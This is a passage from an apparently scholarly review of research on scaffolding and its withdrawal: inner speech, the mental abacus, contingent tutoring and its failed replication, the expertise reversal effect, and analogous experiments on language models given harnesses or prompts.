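If children's speech becomes a permanent inner tool, blocking it should also make adults perform worse. Louise Phillips and colleagues tested this in 1999 with 18- to 25-year-olds on a harder, five-disk version of the tower. Repeating words did not make them less accurate at any level of difficulty, and they worked faster. In a 2009 study by Gregory Wallace and colleagues, 12- to 19-year-olds needed more moves when repeating words, but the comparison condition had no second task, so the extra load of doing two tasks at once could explain the result.

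These studies used different puzzles and procedures, so they can't safely be read as stages of one development. Still, the result from the young adults doesn't fit the theory well. They may have planned in images, or they may have planned in words as children and no longer needed even silent ones, as in the last of Galperin's stages. The tower task can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that saying a word won't impair performance.

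Some adults report that they hardly ever experience inner speech. In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for this and compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and judging whether words rhyme, but just as good at switching between tasks.

The last result matters because several earlier experiments, which Lidstone and colleagues review, found that repeating words disrupts task-switching more than tapping does. This suggested that people switch tasks by silently telling themselves what to do next. Some of Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants, however, seem to manage equally well without that experience. They may use some other cue, or they may talk to themselves without noticing. Their difficulty with rhymes counts somewhat against the second explanation, since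 it suggests that their reports reflect a real difference in how they handle words. A stronger test would have both groups switch tasks while repeating a word. If only those who report a lot of inner speech got worse, the two groups would be using different methods to switch tasks.

Vygotsky's theory can accommodate such people, since he wrote about what inner speech does, not how vivid it feels. But they make it hard to defend the assumption that everyone who grows up in conversation develops the same inner tool. Two people can pass the same withdrawal test by different means, so an average over both will not describe how either of them does it.

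### An abacus in the head

The abacus makes a better test case than conversation because its structure is fixed and anyone can inspect it. On the Japanese type, each column stands for one digit and has four beads worth one and one bead worth five. To show a seven, the user moves the five-bead and two of the ones. Children learn to add by sliding real beads. With practice, they can picture an abacus and slide imaginary beads instead, often moving their fingers in the air. Skilled users can add long lists of multi-digit numbers this way quickly and accurately.

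These children pass a withdrawal test every time they calculate without the device, and their mistakes suggest that they use a mental abacus. In 1984 James Stigler reported that abacus-trained children in Taiwan were prone to answers that were off by exactly five in one column. Misplacing the column's single five-bead produces this error, but there is no particular reason to make it when adding with written digits. Vygotsky's theory predicts that an internalized skill will keep this kind of trace of the original tool.

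The imaginary abacus also has far fewer usable columns than the wooden one. In a 2012 study of trained children in India, Michael Frank and David Barner found that the children could handle long lists of numbers, but their performance dropped sharply when the numbers had more than three or four digits. People can hold only about three or four objects in visual memory at once, and Frank and Barner concluded that a user stores each column as one object, along with the arrangement of its beads. A wooden abacus doesn't have this limit, since its tenth column works as well as its first.

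Frank and Barner also had people calculate while doing a second task. Verbal interference had relatively little effect on children trained in mental abacus, but it disrupted people who had never learned the method. The two groups could therefore reach the same sum in different ways, which the interference helped to distinguish. The result also narrows the claim that reasoning is internalized through speech, since teachers explain the abacus in words but the method children eventually use is mostly nonverbal.

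Neon Brooks and colleagues reported in 2018 that mental abacus users made more and larger finger gestures on longer and harder problems, and calculated significantly worse when a second task interfered with their movements. Perceptual feedback from the gestures was not critical, and the researchers concluded that planning the movements is part of the calculation. Because the hands still play a part, the skill is less fully internalized than the absence of a physical abacus suggests.

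Children who master the mental abacus might already have been good at arithmetic, so Barner and colleagues ran a three-year randomised trial, published in 2016. They assigned 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, to abacus lessons or to a control group. The abacus group did better at arithmetic but did not gain better working memory in general. Children who began with better spatial memory benefited more from the abacus. This is much firmer evidence than the forbidden-colours game offers, because the trial followed the same children over time and compared them with a randomly assigned control group. The children seem to have acquired a specific mental tool, which not all of them could build equally well.

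### How much interference can reveal

Interference experiments can identify the medium of an inner aid, such as words or planned movements, but they reveal little about its content. When a nine-year-old plans badly while saying "Monday", this suggests that she needed words, but the experimenter can't tell which words, or whether they came from a parent, a teacher or nobody in particular. With the abacus, researchers learned more about the content from errors of five and from the limit on columns, but they could recognize these clues only because they already knew how the beads work. When a mother improvises her hints, researchers have no known structure to compare with the child's errors.

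The method also works least well when internalization is most advanced. If an adult's inner speech has shrunk to almost nothing, repeating a word may not interrupt it, and the result will look the same as if she had never used words. An experimenter who finds a specific disruption can therefore be fairly confident that the person was using inner speech, but can conclude very little from finding none. Researchers who study language models can at least record all of a model's internal activity, which nobody can do with a child, but they still have to interpret the record.

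These limits leave the inspectability claim partly right. Leont'ev could watch Nastya turn over each card, and he could only guess what his adult players were doing in their heads. But he could have found out whether their inner signs were verbal by having some of the adults repeat a word between questions while others tapped a foot. If the signs were verbal, the adults repeating the word should have made more mistakes than those tapping, perhaps nearly as many as the schoolchildren made without cards.

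Even when an experiment of this kind succeeds, it blocks the inner aid for only a few seconds. A child can plan in words again as soon as they stop saying "Monday".

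## Tutoring experiments that withdraw help and test the learner alone

An experimenter can supply the words herself instead of blocking a child's inner speech. She can vary the help between children, then withdraw it and see what each child does alone.

### One tutor and thirty children

In the study that introduced the term "scaffolding", Wood and colleagues had one tutor teach thirty children aged three to five to build the wooden pyramid. She let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. The six tutoring functions that Rogoff later listed came from these sessions.

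*The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) calls one of the six "reduction in degrees of freedom", which means leaving the child fewer things to manage at once. Each level of the pyramid except the top has four blocks, which are very hard to join unless the child first makes two pairs. *Aspects of teaching and learning* (Wood, 1986) reports that children often made one pair and then tried to add a third block to it. A tutor could hold the finished pair while the child made the other.

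The tutor had to help the youngest children much more. According to Coggle's *child psychology topic 4*, a set of anonymous study notes and so a weak source, the five-year-olds made over 75% of their constructions unaided, the four-year-olds 50% and the three-year-olds 10%. The notes also report that showing worked better than telling at every age, succeeding 40% of the time against 18% with three-year-olds, and 80% against 57% with five-year-olds.

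But even three-year-olds could recognize a solution before they could produce one. Wood reports that they usually took apart a construction that didn't look like the one they had seen, and almost never took apart one that did. The 1976 paper made this recognition a condition of scaffolding, on the grounds that a child has to understand roughly what a solution looks like before a tutor can help them reach it.

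The study described tutoring well, but it couldn't show that the tutoring caused any learning, because every child had the same tutor and no comparison group spent the same time with the blocks alone. A good tutor also gives the most help to the children who are struggling. In a 2002 lecture, Wood pointed out that if a perfectly contingent tutor had two pupils, one could tell which pupil found the task harder just by watching the tutor. So the children who got the most help might well do worst afterward, even if the help was good for them.

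Wood and Middleton's 1975 study of mothers has a similar problem. The more contingent a mother's help was, the more her child could do alone afterward. The contingent help may have caused this, but some children may also be easier to help contingently, for example because they attend to what their mothers say and show clearly when they are stuck.

Observation can at least show the order in which abilities appear. Stone describes a 1984 study by Robert Hodapp and colleagues, who visited 17 mothers and their babies every month while the babies were 8 to 16 months old. Babies could find their hidden mother in a game at least a month before they showed the same skill in less interactive settings, such as Piaget's test of whether a baby searches for a hidden object. Vygotsky's theory predicts this order. But the game was familiar and the test was new, so familiarity may have helped the babies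 more than having a partner did.

### The 1978 experiment

David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton trained a tutor to teach by four different rules, to separate the effect of the teaching from that of the child. They assigned 32 three-year-olds to four groups of eight. In the contingent group, the tutor moved one step up Wood's five levels of control after a failure and one step down after a success. In the demonstration group, she always showed the child what to do, and in the verbal group, she only talked. In the "swing" group, she alternated between the most and the least explicit help, regardless of how the child did. Each child then tried to build the pyramid alone.

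The swing group is the most useful comparison because its children also got a mixture of strong and weak help, but the mixture did not depend on their successes and failures. If the contingent group did better, the timing of the help would be a plausible reason.

The contingent group did much better. The education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, gives the effect sizes as 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. For comparison, the average heights of adult men and women differ by about two standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 3.25 would put the average child in the contingent group above more than 99.9% of the children in the comparison group.

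Teaching with words alone had worked poorly. Wood recalls that every child taught this way began by trying to do as the tutor asked. When she told them to put the four biggest blocks together, they never picked the smallest ones, and they usually tried to fit pegs into holes. But they didn't understand enough to finish.

Stone points out that nobody measured what the children could do before the lesson, which leaves the result ambiguous. With groups of eight, random assignment can easily put several quick or confident children in the same group. Groups this small also exaggerate the effects they detect, because a simple comparison reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only when the groups differ by about 1.1 standard deviations.

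Hendrick suggests that the effect was so big because the samples were small. Small samples can explain an effect of 1.1, but probably not one of 3.25. If contingent help made no difference and the scores were roughly normal, chance would produce a gap that large between two groups of eight less than once in ten thousand tries. The gap might have come from the help itself, or from the tutor, who knew which rule she was following and could have been livelier with children she expected to do well.

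For decades, nobody directly replicated the 1978 experiment. Wood said in 2002 that about twenty other studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring, done in various settings, had provided "pretty good confirming evidence".

### The replication

Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, finally repeated the experiment. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of instruction, then tested each child alone. They scored how much of the task the children completed and how efficiently and independently they worked.

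Contingent help gave the children no advantage on any of these measures. According to Hendrick, the researchers also found strong evidence for no difference using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of a difference and of no difference. With about 70 children in each group, a simple comparison would detect a true gap of half a standard deviation more than 80% of the time. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it is very unlikely to have missed one similar in size to the 1978 result.

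Differences in procedure are less likely than usual to explain this failed replication. Smit and colleagues matched the original instruction times, and their tutors followed the assigned rules 68.9% of the time, against 70% in 1978. (Wood's 1986 chapter puts the original tutor's accuracy at about 85%, so the two accounts may count different things.) Hendrick mentions several tutors and 26 locations, so Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* overstates the match when it calls the two studies completely identical. Using more tutors is an improvement because it makes the result depend less on one person's manner with children.

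The tutor broke the rule nearly a third of the time, so this may not have been a fair test, and a perfectly contingent tutor might do better. But the 1978 tutor reportedly produced an enormous effect with about the same accuracy, and a rule that trained tutors can't follow more reliably than this isn't much use to a teacher with thirty pupils.

Another possibility is that differences in how much feedback the groups got hid the effect of the instruction. *Is it Instruction or Feedback*, a student thesis, examined this in videos of 80 of the children. The type of instruction affected how much feedback the children got, but this amount had no significant effect on how well they did. With around 20 children per group, the thesis could have detected only fairly large effects.

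The replication also counts a little against the prediction, drawn from Vygotsky's theory, that a tutor's way of teaching should leave traces in the child's solo work. The groups did equally well and didn't differ in efficiency or independence. But two children can build equally efficiently in different ways, so a better test would compare the order in which they picked up the blocks and the mistakes they made.

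In the replication, adults taught three-year-olds the puzzle in four different ways for the same amount of time, and contingent tutoring was no better than the other methods. Because all four groups received instruction, the study can't show whether tutoring works better than leaving a child alone with the blocks.

### What might explain the difference

Smit offers several explanations for why the rule didn't help, most of them in conversation with Hendrick. She suspects that attention was part of the reason, since many of the children lost interest. Their command of language also varied widely, and in a pilot study the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones. This may well explain why the rule failed in the replication, but not why it seemed to work so well in 1978, when the children were also three years old.

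Her other explanation is that the rule specifies how much help the tutor should give but not what counts as a failure. A child who hasn't started may be thinking, shy, or lost, and a tutor who steps in at once may interrupt a child who was about to find the answer. Smit told Hendrick that some well-intended help is really control, and that teachers need to be able to watch a child struggle without walking away.

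Wood had come to a similar view long before the replication. In the 2002 lecture, he said of deciding when to intervene, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore". He also described a case that the rule can't settle, in which a tutor suggests a step and the child does something else that is also useful. By the rule, the child has failed to follow the suggestion and needs more help. Wood would follow the child if the order of the steps doesn't matter, but he admitted that a tutor would find it very difficult to change her goal in the middle of an exchange.

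When David and Heather Wood built a computer tutor, they couldn't work out how long it should wait before offering help, so they had it help only when a pupil asked. The computer then adjusted the amount of help by the contingency rule. But David Wood told his audience that children who know less tend to be worse at asking for help and make less use of the help they get.

Smit told Hendrick that when she wrote to Wood about her results, Wood replied that "the ecology of infants has changed a lot these days". He still thought preschoolers could learn the task. Young children's lives have certainly changed since the 1970s, but the replication counts against this as an explanation, because the demonstration, verbal and swing groups did about as well as their counterparts in 1978. If three-year-olds had become worse at this sort of puzzle, or at learning from adults, those groups should have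 done worse too. To explain the results, a change would have to affect only how children respond to contingent help, and Wood doesn't seem to have proposed one.

The 1978 contingent group is therefore the outlier. Hendrick reports that those eight children attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication. They may have been unusually keen, or their tutor may have made them so. It is hard to tell after nearly fifty years, but either explanation is more plausible than a teaching rule having such a large effect in one experiment and no detectable effect in another nine times the size.

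FORRT's registry of replications lists no other replication of the 1978 study in its entry *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*. Some experiments on different tasks favour contingent help. Stone describes one from 1991 in which Pacifici and Bearison tested 29 three-year-olds on puzzles before and after a lesson. Nine children worked with their mothers, and twenty with an experimenter who adjusted her help by a fixed scale. Both groups improved, the experimenter's group more. But mothers and experimenters differ in many ways besides contingency, and children may concentrate harder for a stranger.

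A 1993 experiment by Day and Cordon is better evidence. They taught a balance-scale task to 64 third-graders, half with contingent help and half without. Those who got it learned faster and retained more, even after controlling for impulsivity, independence and verbal intelligence. These children were old enough to sit through a lesson, which fits Smit's suspicion about attention. But the sample was small, and after what happened to the pyramid result, it would be unwise to rely on this one until someone repeats it.

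### Instructions that fade into silence

Fading can also follow a fixed plan, as it did in Donald Meichenbaum and Joseph Goodman's *Training impulsive children to talk to themselves* (1971). In their first study they worked with second-graders from a remedial class, many of whom were hyperactive or had poor self-control. An adult first did a task while talking himself through it, and then the child did it while the adult gave the instructions. Next the child did the task while instructing herself aloud, then in a whisper, and finally silently. The sequence is close to the later part of Galperin's.

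Most of what the adult said could apply to any task. He asked himself what he had to do, reminded himself to go slowly, praised himself, and made deliberate mistakes to show how to correct them calmly. The aim was to teach the children to manage themselves in a way that would carry over to new tasks.

After four half-hour sessions, the five trained children did better than two comparison groups on printed mazes, the nonverbal part of an intelligence test and a measure of impulsiveness. They were still ahead a month later. One comparison group had spent the same time with the adult on the same materials without learning to instruct themselves, so practice and attention alone don't easily explain the gain. The pyramid studies of the 1970s lacked this kind of control, but the groups here were even smaller, with five children each instead of eight.

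However, the children's classroom behaviour did not measurably improve. They had learned to slow down when an adult tested them, but there was no sign that they did so in class, where nobody had asked them to.

Meichenbaum and Goodman's second study tested impulsive children in kindergarten and first grade. Children who only watched an adult talk himself through a picture-matching task became slower to answer but made about as many errors as before. Those who also practised instructing themselves made fewer errors. Practising the words seems to have helped, which fits Vygotsky's view of what self-directed speech is for. But all the children who practised aloud went on to whisper and then to instruct themselves silently, so the study can't show whether this fading helped.

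Later results were mixed. In 1989, Dush, Hirt and Schroeder combined 48 studies of this kind of training and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation over no treatment or a placebo. But in 1985, Abikoff and Gittelman had found that 16 weeks of cognitive training added no benefit for hyperactive children already taking stimulants.

### A curriculum built on fading

Elena Bodrova and Deborah Leong applied the same ideas to a whole school day in Tools of the Mind, a preschool and kindergarten curriculum based on Vygotsky's work. Before children play, they draw or write a plan, and the teacher reminds them of it if they drift. When two children share a book, the listener holds a picture of an ear to remind her that it isn't her turn to talk. After some weeks the children should no longer need the picture.

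In the first results, published in *Science* in 2007, Adele Diamond and colleagues reported that children from low-income families who had followed the curriculum did much better than children in a comparison programme on computer tasks that required them to resist an obvious response. The children had no pictures of ears during the test, so the result looked like internalized self-control. But the researchers hadn't tested the children's self-control at the start, and the study covered 147 children in a single school district.

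Larger trials were less encouraging. In a national study of Head Start, the US preschool programme for poor families, Pamela Morris and colleagues (2014) found that a version of the curriculum improved children's understanding of emotions but not their self-regulation. In a trial in about 60 preschool classrooms, Kimberly Nesbitt and Dale Farran (2021) found that children in the Tools classrooms gained no more in self-regulation or school skills than the others. Clancy Blair and Cybele Raver (2014) did find benefits in a randomised trial with 759 kindergarten children, with the largest in high-poverty schools. Alex Baron and colleagues (2017) pooled six studies and found a clear benefit only in mathematics, where it was small. The estimates for self-regulation were positive but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

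Blair and Raver may have got better results because kindergarten children are older than preschoolers. The curriculum is also hard to teach as its designers intended, and the comparison classrooms may have had good methods of their own. Each trial compared a whole curriculum with whatever the other schools were doing, so we can't tell from these trials whether the disappearing ear picture has any effect. For the same reason, better results in the larger trials wouldn't have been good evidence for fading either.

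### Whether fading adds anything

The evidence that help works is much stronger than the evidence for any schedule of withdrawing it. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring for schoolchildren and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. The pupils generally took the tests without their tutors, so the gain measures how much better they did than untutored children once help was withdrawn.

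The most relevant meta-analysis on fading is by Brian Belland and colleagues (2017), who combined 144 experiments on computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The scaffolds raised scores on cognitive measures by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. The benefit was about the same whether or not the software changed its support over time, and it didn't depend on what triggered the change, such as the pupil's performance or a fixed timetable.

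That comparison is weaker than it looks because it is between different groups of studies. The programs with fading also differed from those without it in subject, length and the age of the pupils, and any of these differences could hide a real benefit. Fading may also be worthwhile because guidance that helps a beginner can hinder a more skilled learner. But a teacher deciding how quickly to withdraw help, or a developer deciding how quickly to shorten the hints in a model's training, can't assume that good evidence supports the 1978 rule.

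## Experiments that give the same guidance to weaker and stronger learners

Psychologists test whether guidance that helps beginners can hinder more skilled learners by giving the same guidance to both groups. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed experiments in which teaching methods that worked very well for beginners lost their benefit for more experienced learners, and sometimes made them learn less. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models, and the results look much the same at first.

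### Crossing guidance with prior knowledge

The simplest version of the experiment has four groups. Beginners and more advanced learners each get either a lot of guidance or a little, and everyone then takes the same test. Suppose the beginners average 60 points with a lot of guidance and 45 with a little, while the advanced learners average 75 with a lot and 82 with a little. The extra guidance then raises the beginners' average by 15 points and lowers the advanced learners' average by 7.

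The advanced learners still score higher than the novices with both teaching methods, which is usual according to Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. Only the ranking of the two methods reverses. Kalyuga adds that the reversal is often partial, so that guidance that helps novices makes no difference to people who know more. "Expert" here means anyone who knows relatively more about a particular kind of task, which is a lower standard than in ordinary speech.

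In *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues tested mechanical trade apprentices who were new to the material. Some studied worked examples, which are problems with step-by-step solutions, while others solved problems themselves. At first, the apprentices who studied examples did better on the tests and rated the work as less mentally demanding. As the apprentices gained experience, solving problems became the better method, and the researchers concluded that the examples had become redundant.

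Comparing beginners with people who already know the subject is less convincing, because the two groups usually differ in more than knowledge. The advanced learners may be more interested in the subject or quicker to learn anything, and either could change how they respond to guidance. One remedy is to choose at random who gets more knowledge. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* describes an experiment that did this with 93 students learning statistics. The researchers randomly chose which students became relative "experts" by reading extra material in an introductory text. They also randomly chose which students got explanations from a computer program. These "experts" had only read a fuller introduction, but any difference in how the two groups responded to the explanations must come from that introduction or from luck.

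### Crowded memory or lost motivation

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in working memory at once. People get around this limit by using what they know to group several items into one. In Kalyuga's example, 25 × 25 × 4 is much easier for someone who already knows what 25 × 4 is. A beginner has few such shortcuts, so a worked example saves her from searching for the solution by trial and error. An expert already has a procedure, so if she also gets a worked example, she has to check one against the other, which uses working memory she could have used on the problem.

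Kalyuga illustrates this with a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues, who gave people extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Novices learned better when each line came with a modern English translation and explanatory notes, while Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone. The experts who had the notes also reported a higher mental load. The researchers thought this was because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

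Experts might instead lose interest. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, suggests that support makes a beginner feel competent but makes a more knowledgeable student feel less autonomous. A study of university students by Nückles and colleagues, also from 2010, fits this explanation. The students kept learning journals for a psychology course, and only some got prompts to guide their writing. The prompts helped at first. By the second half of the semester, the two groups were learning equally well, but the students with prompts were less motivated and put in less effort.

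Gunter Daniel Rey and Florian Buchwald compared the working-memory and motivation explanations in a 2011 paper. The two are hard to tell apart without measuring mental load and motivation separately, and even then the measures can overlap. The Shakespeare experts rated their own mental load, and a reader who finds notes irritating may well call them demanding. In the journal study, the prompts lowered motivation, but students who had them learned no less than those who had none, so the study shows no reversal in learning. Working memory is therefore the better-supported explanation for cases in which guidance does harm, though readers' own ratings are weak evidence for it.

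The working-memory explanation can also become too flexible. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* points out that the original formulation ties redundancy only to the amount of information relative to what the learner already knows, and doesn't specify how expertise changes the effect of a teaching method. A researcher could therefore see guidance fail and decide afterward that it was redundant. To avoid this, researchers have to measure learners' knowledge beforehand and predict who will do worse with guidance.

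### Fading a worked example

Worked examples can fade one step at a time. The first problem comes with a full solution, the next comes with a solution that leaves out one step for the pupil to fill in, and later solutions leave out more until the pupil solves a whole problem alone.

Nückles and colleagues similarly removed journal prompts gradually for each student, depending on how well that student had done in the previous stage. According to Kalyuga, these students outperformed others who kept all the prompts. This tests fading more directly than the meta-analysis by Belland and colleagues, but it mainly shows that the prompts should end at some point. Showing that the gradual schedule itself helped would also require a group whose prompts stopped all at once.

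Critics argued that worked examples might look good only because researchers compared them with leaving students to solve problems without any support. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments that addressed this objection by using a Cognitive Tutor, a program that already supports students as they solve problems. The researchers compared the standard program with a version that included faded worked examples. In the first experiment, students given the examples acquired about as much skill and understanding in less time. They also learned more efficiently in the second experiment.

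The standard program had no worked examples, so the saving could have come from the examples themselves rather than from fading them. In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, a description of a related project, LearnLab expected examples to beat supported problem solving only at the very beginning of a sequence of lessons. The expertise reversal effect would also suggest that the benefit is largest then.

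### Sixty studies together

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect. It covered 176 effect sizes from 60 experimental studies with 5,924 participants (Malamed, *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*). Learning & the Brain reports that people with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned less with high support, by 0.428 standard deviations.

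If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would do better than about 69% of novices with low support, while the average expert with high support would do better than only about 33% of experts with low support. So on average, experts learned less with high support than with low support, though they may still have learned something from the lesson. This doesn't happen in every study, as the journal prompts show. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education Interventions* cites another exception, in which seeing correct examples before erroneous ones helped novices and had little effect on experts.

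Malamed reports that helping novices has a stronger effect than withholding help from experts. If a teacher had equal numbers of novices and experts and had to treat them all alike, giving help would therefore be slightly better than withholding it.

According to Learning & the Brain, the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, so Shakespeare is a slightly unrepresentative example. The meta-analysis included few studies in primary schools and therefore has little bearing on the three-year-olds in the pyramid experiments, who were all beginners anyway.

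It also does not support the contingency rule that failed to replicate, because the expertise reversal effect depends on how much a learner already knows, which usually changes little within a single lesson. Teachers could give advanced pupils less structure without applying the rule from moment to moment.

A learner who has internalized a scaffold and then gets it back is in much the same position as these experts. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to expect people to do worse in a reintroduction test, at least when they can't easily ignore the scaffold. But the meta-analysis is about how much people learn from guidance, whereas a reintroduction test measures how well they perform while they have the guidance.

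### A harness for a weaker and a stronger model

Experiments that vary the guidance given to language models usually do not train the models, so they can show whether a scaffold helps a model but not whether the model has internalized it.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the four-group design. In this study, AI models built harnesses for other models to use in answering questions about what people know, believe or want, such as where someone thinks an object is after another person has moved it. The builder model got 195 sample questions with answers and could write any instructions or code. The researchers ran this process 72 times, testing each finished harness on 3,900 questions. Five builders made harnesses for both a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one, Gemini-3.5-flash. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers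 on each of four sets of questions.

| Questions | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With harness | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM: did a character notice a change? | 50 | 89 | 49 | 92 |
| Hi-ToM: beliefs about other people's beliefs | 57 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| MMToM-QA: goals and beliefs behind household actions | 41 | 70 | 75 | 84 |
| MuMA-ToM: goals and beliefs of people interacting | 47 | 71 | 98 | 96 |

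Overall, the harnesses added 26 percentage points for the weaker model and 11 for the stronger one. The stronger model scored below its unaided score in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and question set, while the weaker model never did. The stronger model gained most on the one question set where it had been weak, which fits Kalyuga's point that expertise is specific to a task.

Qian and colleagues found that the gain correlated strongly with how many questions the model got wrong by itself (*r* = .75). They conclude that a scaffold mainly helps a model reliably use abilities it already has, and that it can disrupt correct answers when there are few errors to fix.

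However, their own analysis suggests a simpler explanation, which is that many of the harnesses answered questions with ordinary code instead of using the model. In the GPT-5.4-mini runs that recorded the source of each answer, fixed code or rules supplied about 94% of the BigToM answers on average. Harnesses that relied more on code also tended to be more accurate (*r* = .72). In one run, code answered practically everything and got 88% right, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

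This is offloading, and it could produce the whole pattern by itself. Suppose a program answers 90% of the questions correctly whichever model it replaces. A model that scores 49% alone gains 41 points, and one that scores 98% loses 8. If *c* is the program's score and *b* is the model's score alone, the gain is *c* − *b* and the room for improvement is 100 − *b*. Because *c* is the same for every model, the two are perfectly correlated, even without unused ability or overload. Most real harnesses mixed code with calls to the model, so this arithmetic probably explains only part of the result, but it makes the correlation weak evidence about what happens inside the model.

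The stronger model's losses weren't inevitable either. A harness that people had designed for this kind of question brought both models to about 94%.

### Prompts for a model that already reasons

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) avoided the problem of code by changing only the prompt. The questions came from Hotelling's model, a standard economic model in which competing firms choose their locations and prices. Singh tested GPT-4.1-mini, which starts its answer immediately, and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Each answered eight questions in three wordings under five conditions, with three repetitions, giving 720 responses across both models. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each prompt changed the average score.

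| The prompt told the model to | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a framework before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions in its reasoning | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, then make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against its own conclusions | −0.57 | −1.47 |

Singh argues that a scaffold should supply what a model lacks and not duplicate what it already does. In this view, GPT-5-mini already deliberates, so telling it to commit to a framework interferes, while dividing the work into phases organizes its deliberation. The two models did respond differently to the commitment prompt (*p* = .040) and the three-phase prompt (*p* = .002). But both prompts ask the model to set out its approach before solving the problem, so it seems hard to predict which one would duplicate what the model already does. The 0.31-point gain from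 phases is also uncertain, since a simple test on Singh's scores for the eight questions gives a *p*-value of about .1. The harm from extra deliberation is therefore better established than the benefit from phases.

The experiment compares two ways of producing an answer more than two levels of skill. Without any scaffold, the models had similar average scores, 6.25 for GPT-4.1-mini and 6.55 for GPT-5-mini. If the prompts interfered because a model was already good at a question, the difference between the models' responses should have depended on how hard the question was, but Singh found no significant relationship for either prompt.

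One question does fit the human pattern. When asked to identify a cost structure from data, GPT-5-mini scored only 4.22, against GPT-4.1-mini's 8.61. The commitment prompt raised GPT-5-mini's score to 5.16 on this question and lowered it on all the others.

Singh also claims that the three-phase prompt closes the gap between knowing a principle and applying it, based on 27 answers per condition to three of the questions. With that prompt, GPT-5-mini identified the right principle in 25.9% of its answers and carried out the solution correctly in 25.9%. Without a scaffold, the figures were 37.0% and 18.5%. The two rates became equal partly because the model identified the right principle less often, and successful solutions rose only from five to seven. Singh still reports a gap between knowing and doing in 14.8% of the answers. The wider conclusion about duplicated reasoning also needs testing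 on more models, since both models tested came from OpenAI and better ones have replaced them.

### A scaffold that had worked on people

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task already used in a human experiment, which allows a direct comparison with people. The teacher sees a map of points joined by one-way links, with a reward at each point. The teacher also sees the route an imaginary learner took, which was the best one the learner knew of, though it didn't know all the links. The teacher then reveals one link to the learner and is scored on how much this is expected to improve the learner's next route.

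A good teacher uses the learner's route to work out which links the learner probably doesn't know. An easier rule is to reveal a link between points with high rewards. This often works, but the learner may already know that link. In the human experiment, some participants first had to mark three links that the learner might not know. This improved their teaching, and they still taught better than others on later maps where they no longer had to mark anything.

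Harootonian and colleagues gave 12 language models the same exercise. Each simulated teacher worked through 15 practice maps, with or without the marking step, and then five test maps without it. The models generally marked sensible links, but the marking step didn't reliably make them better teachers afterward. Several taught worse after practising with a scaffold, especially the scaffold that had them mark high-reward links. Some models already taught worse during practice, when they chose what to teach immediately after marking the links.

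Most of the models hardly needed the scaffolds. In an earlier round without them, these models scored close to an ideal teacher, and their choices fitted a strategy of inferring what the learner knew. The human participants had been more divided, with some reasoning about the learner and others following the reward rule. A scaffold that moves people from the rule to reasoning can add little to a model whose choices already look like reasoning. If a scaffold adds no benefit, a withdrawal test can't measure how much of the benefit remains.

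The test also left part of the scaffold in place. The researchers kept the whole conversation in each model's context, including the links it had marked during practice, so a model could still read 15 examples of the marking step while it taught the test maps. Even if teaching had improved, those examples might have been the cause.

### Why similar results can have different causes

Among both people and models, help can do less for learners that make fewer mistakes, and sometimes it harms them. We should expect this from almost any aid. A spelling checker helps a poor speller more than a good one, and it occasionally replaces a correct but unusual word with a wrong one. Neither effect implies that the good speller has an overloaded memory or has lost interest.

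The proposed causes differ too. Psychologists attribute the human effect to limited working memory or a loss of motivation. A model can read far more text at once than a person can hold in mind, and a paragraph of instructions takes up little of that space. Extra text might still distract a model, but that would need separate evidence. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that people fall back on the reward rule because reasoning about a learner takes effort, and that models may not be limited by that effort in the same way. If so, the marking step may help people by making that reasoning easier, which models wouldn't need. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, some of the harm may have come from code that overrode a correct answer, which is quite different from a student being unable to ignore the notes.

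To find a shared cause, researchers would have to vary each possible cause separately. They could give a strong model a correct hint that it doesn't need, an irrelevant passage of the same length, or an instruction to use a different but equally good method. The hint and the passage should do about equal harm if length is the problem, but the hint should do more if the problem is redundancy. If the model does worst when told to change its method, the cause is probably a conflict between procedures. A study of people could make the same comparison and add a group who can choose whether to read the hint. If the harm comes from a loss of autonomy, having that choice should remove most of it.

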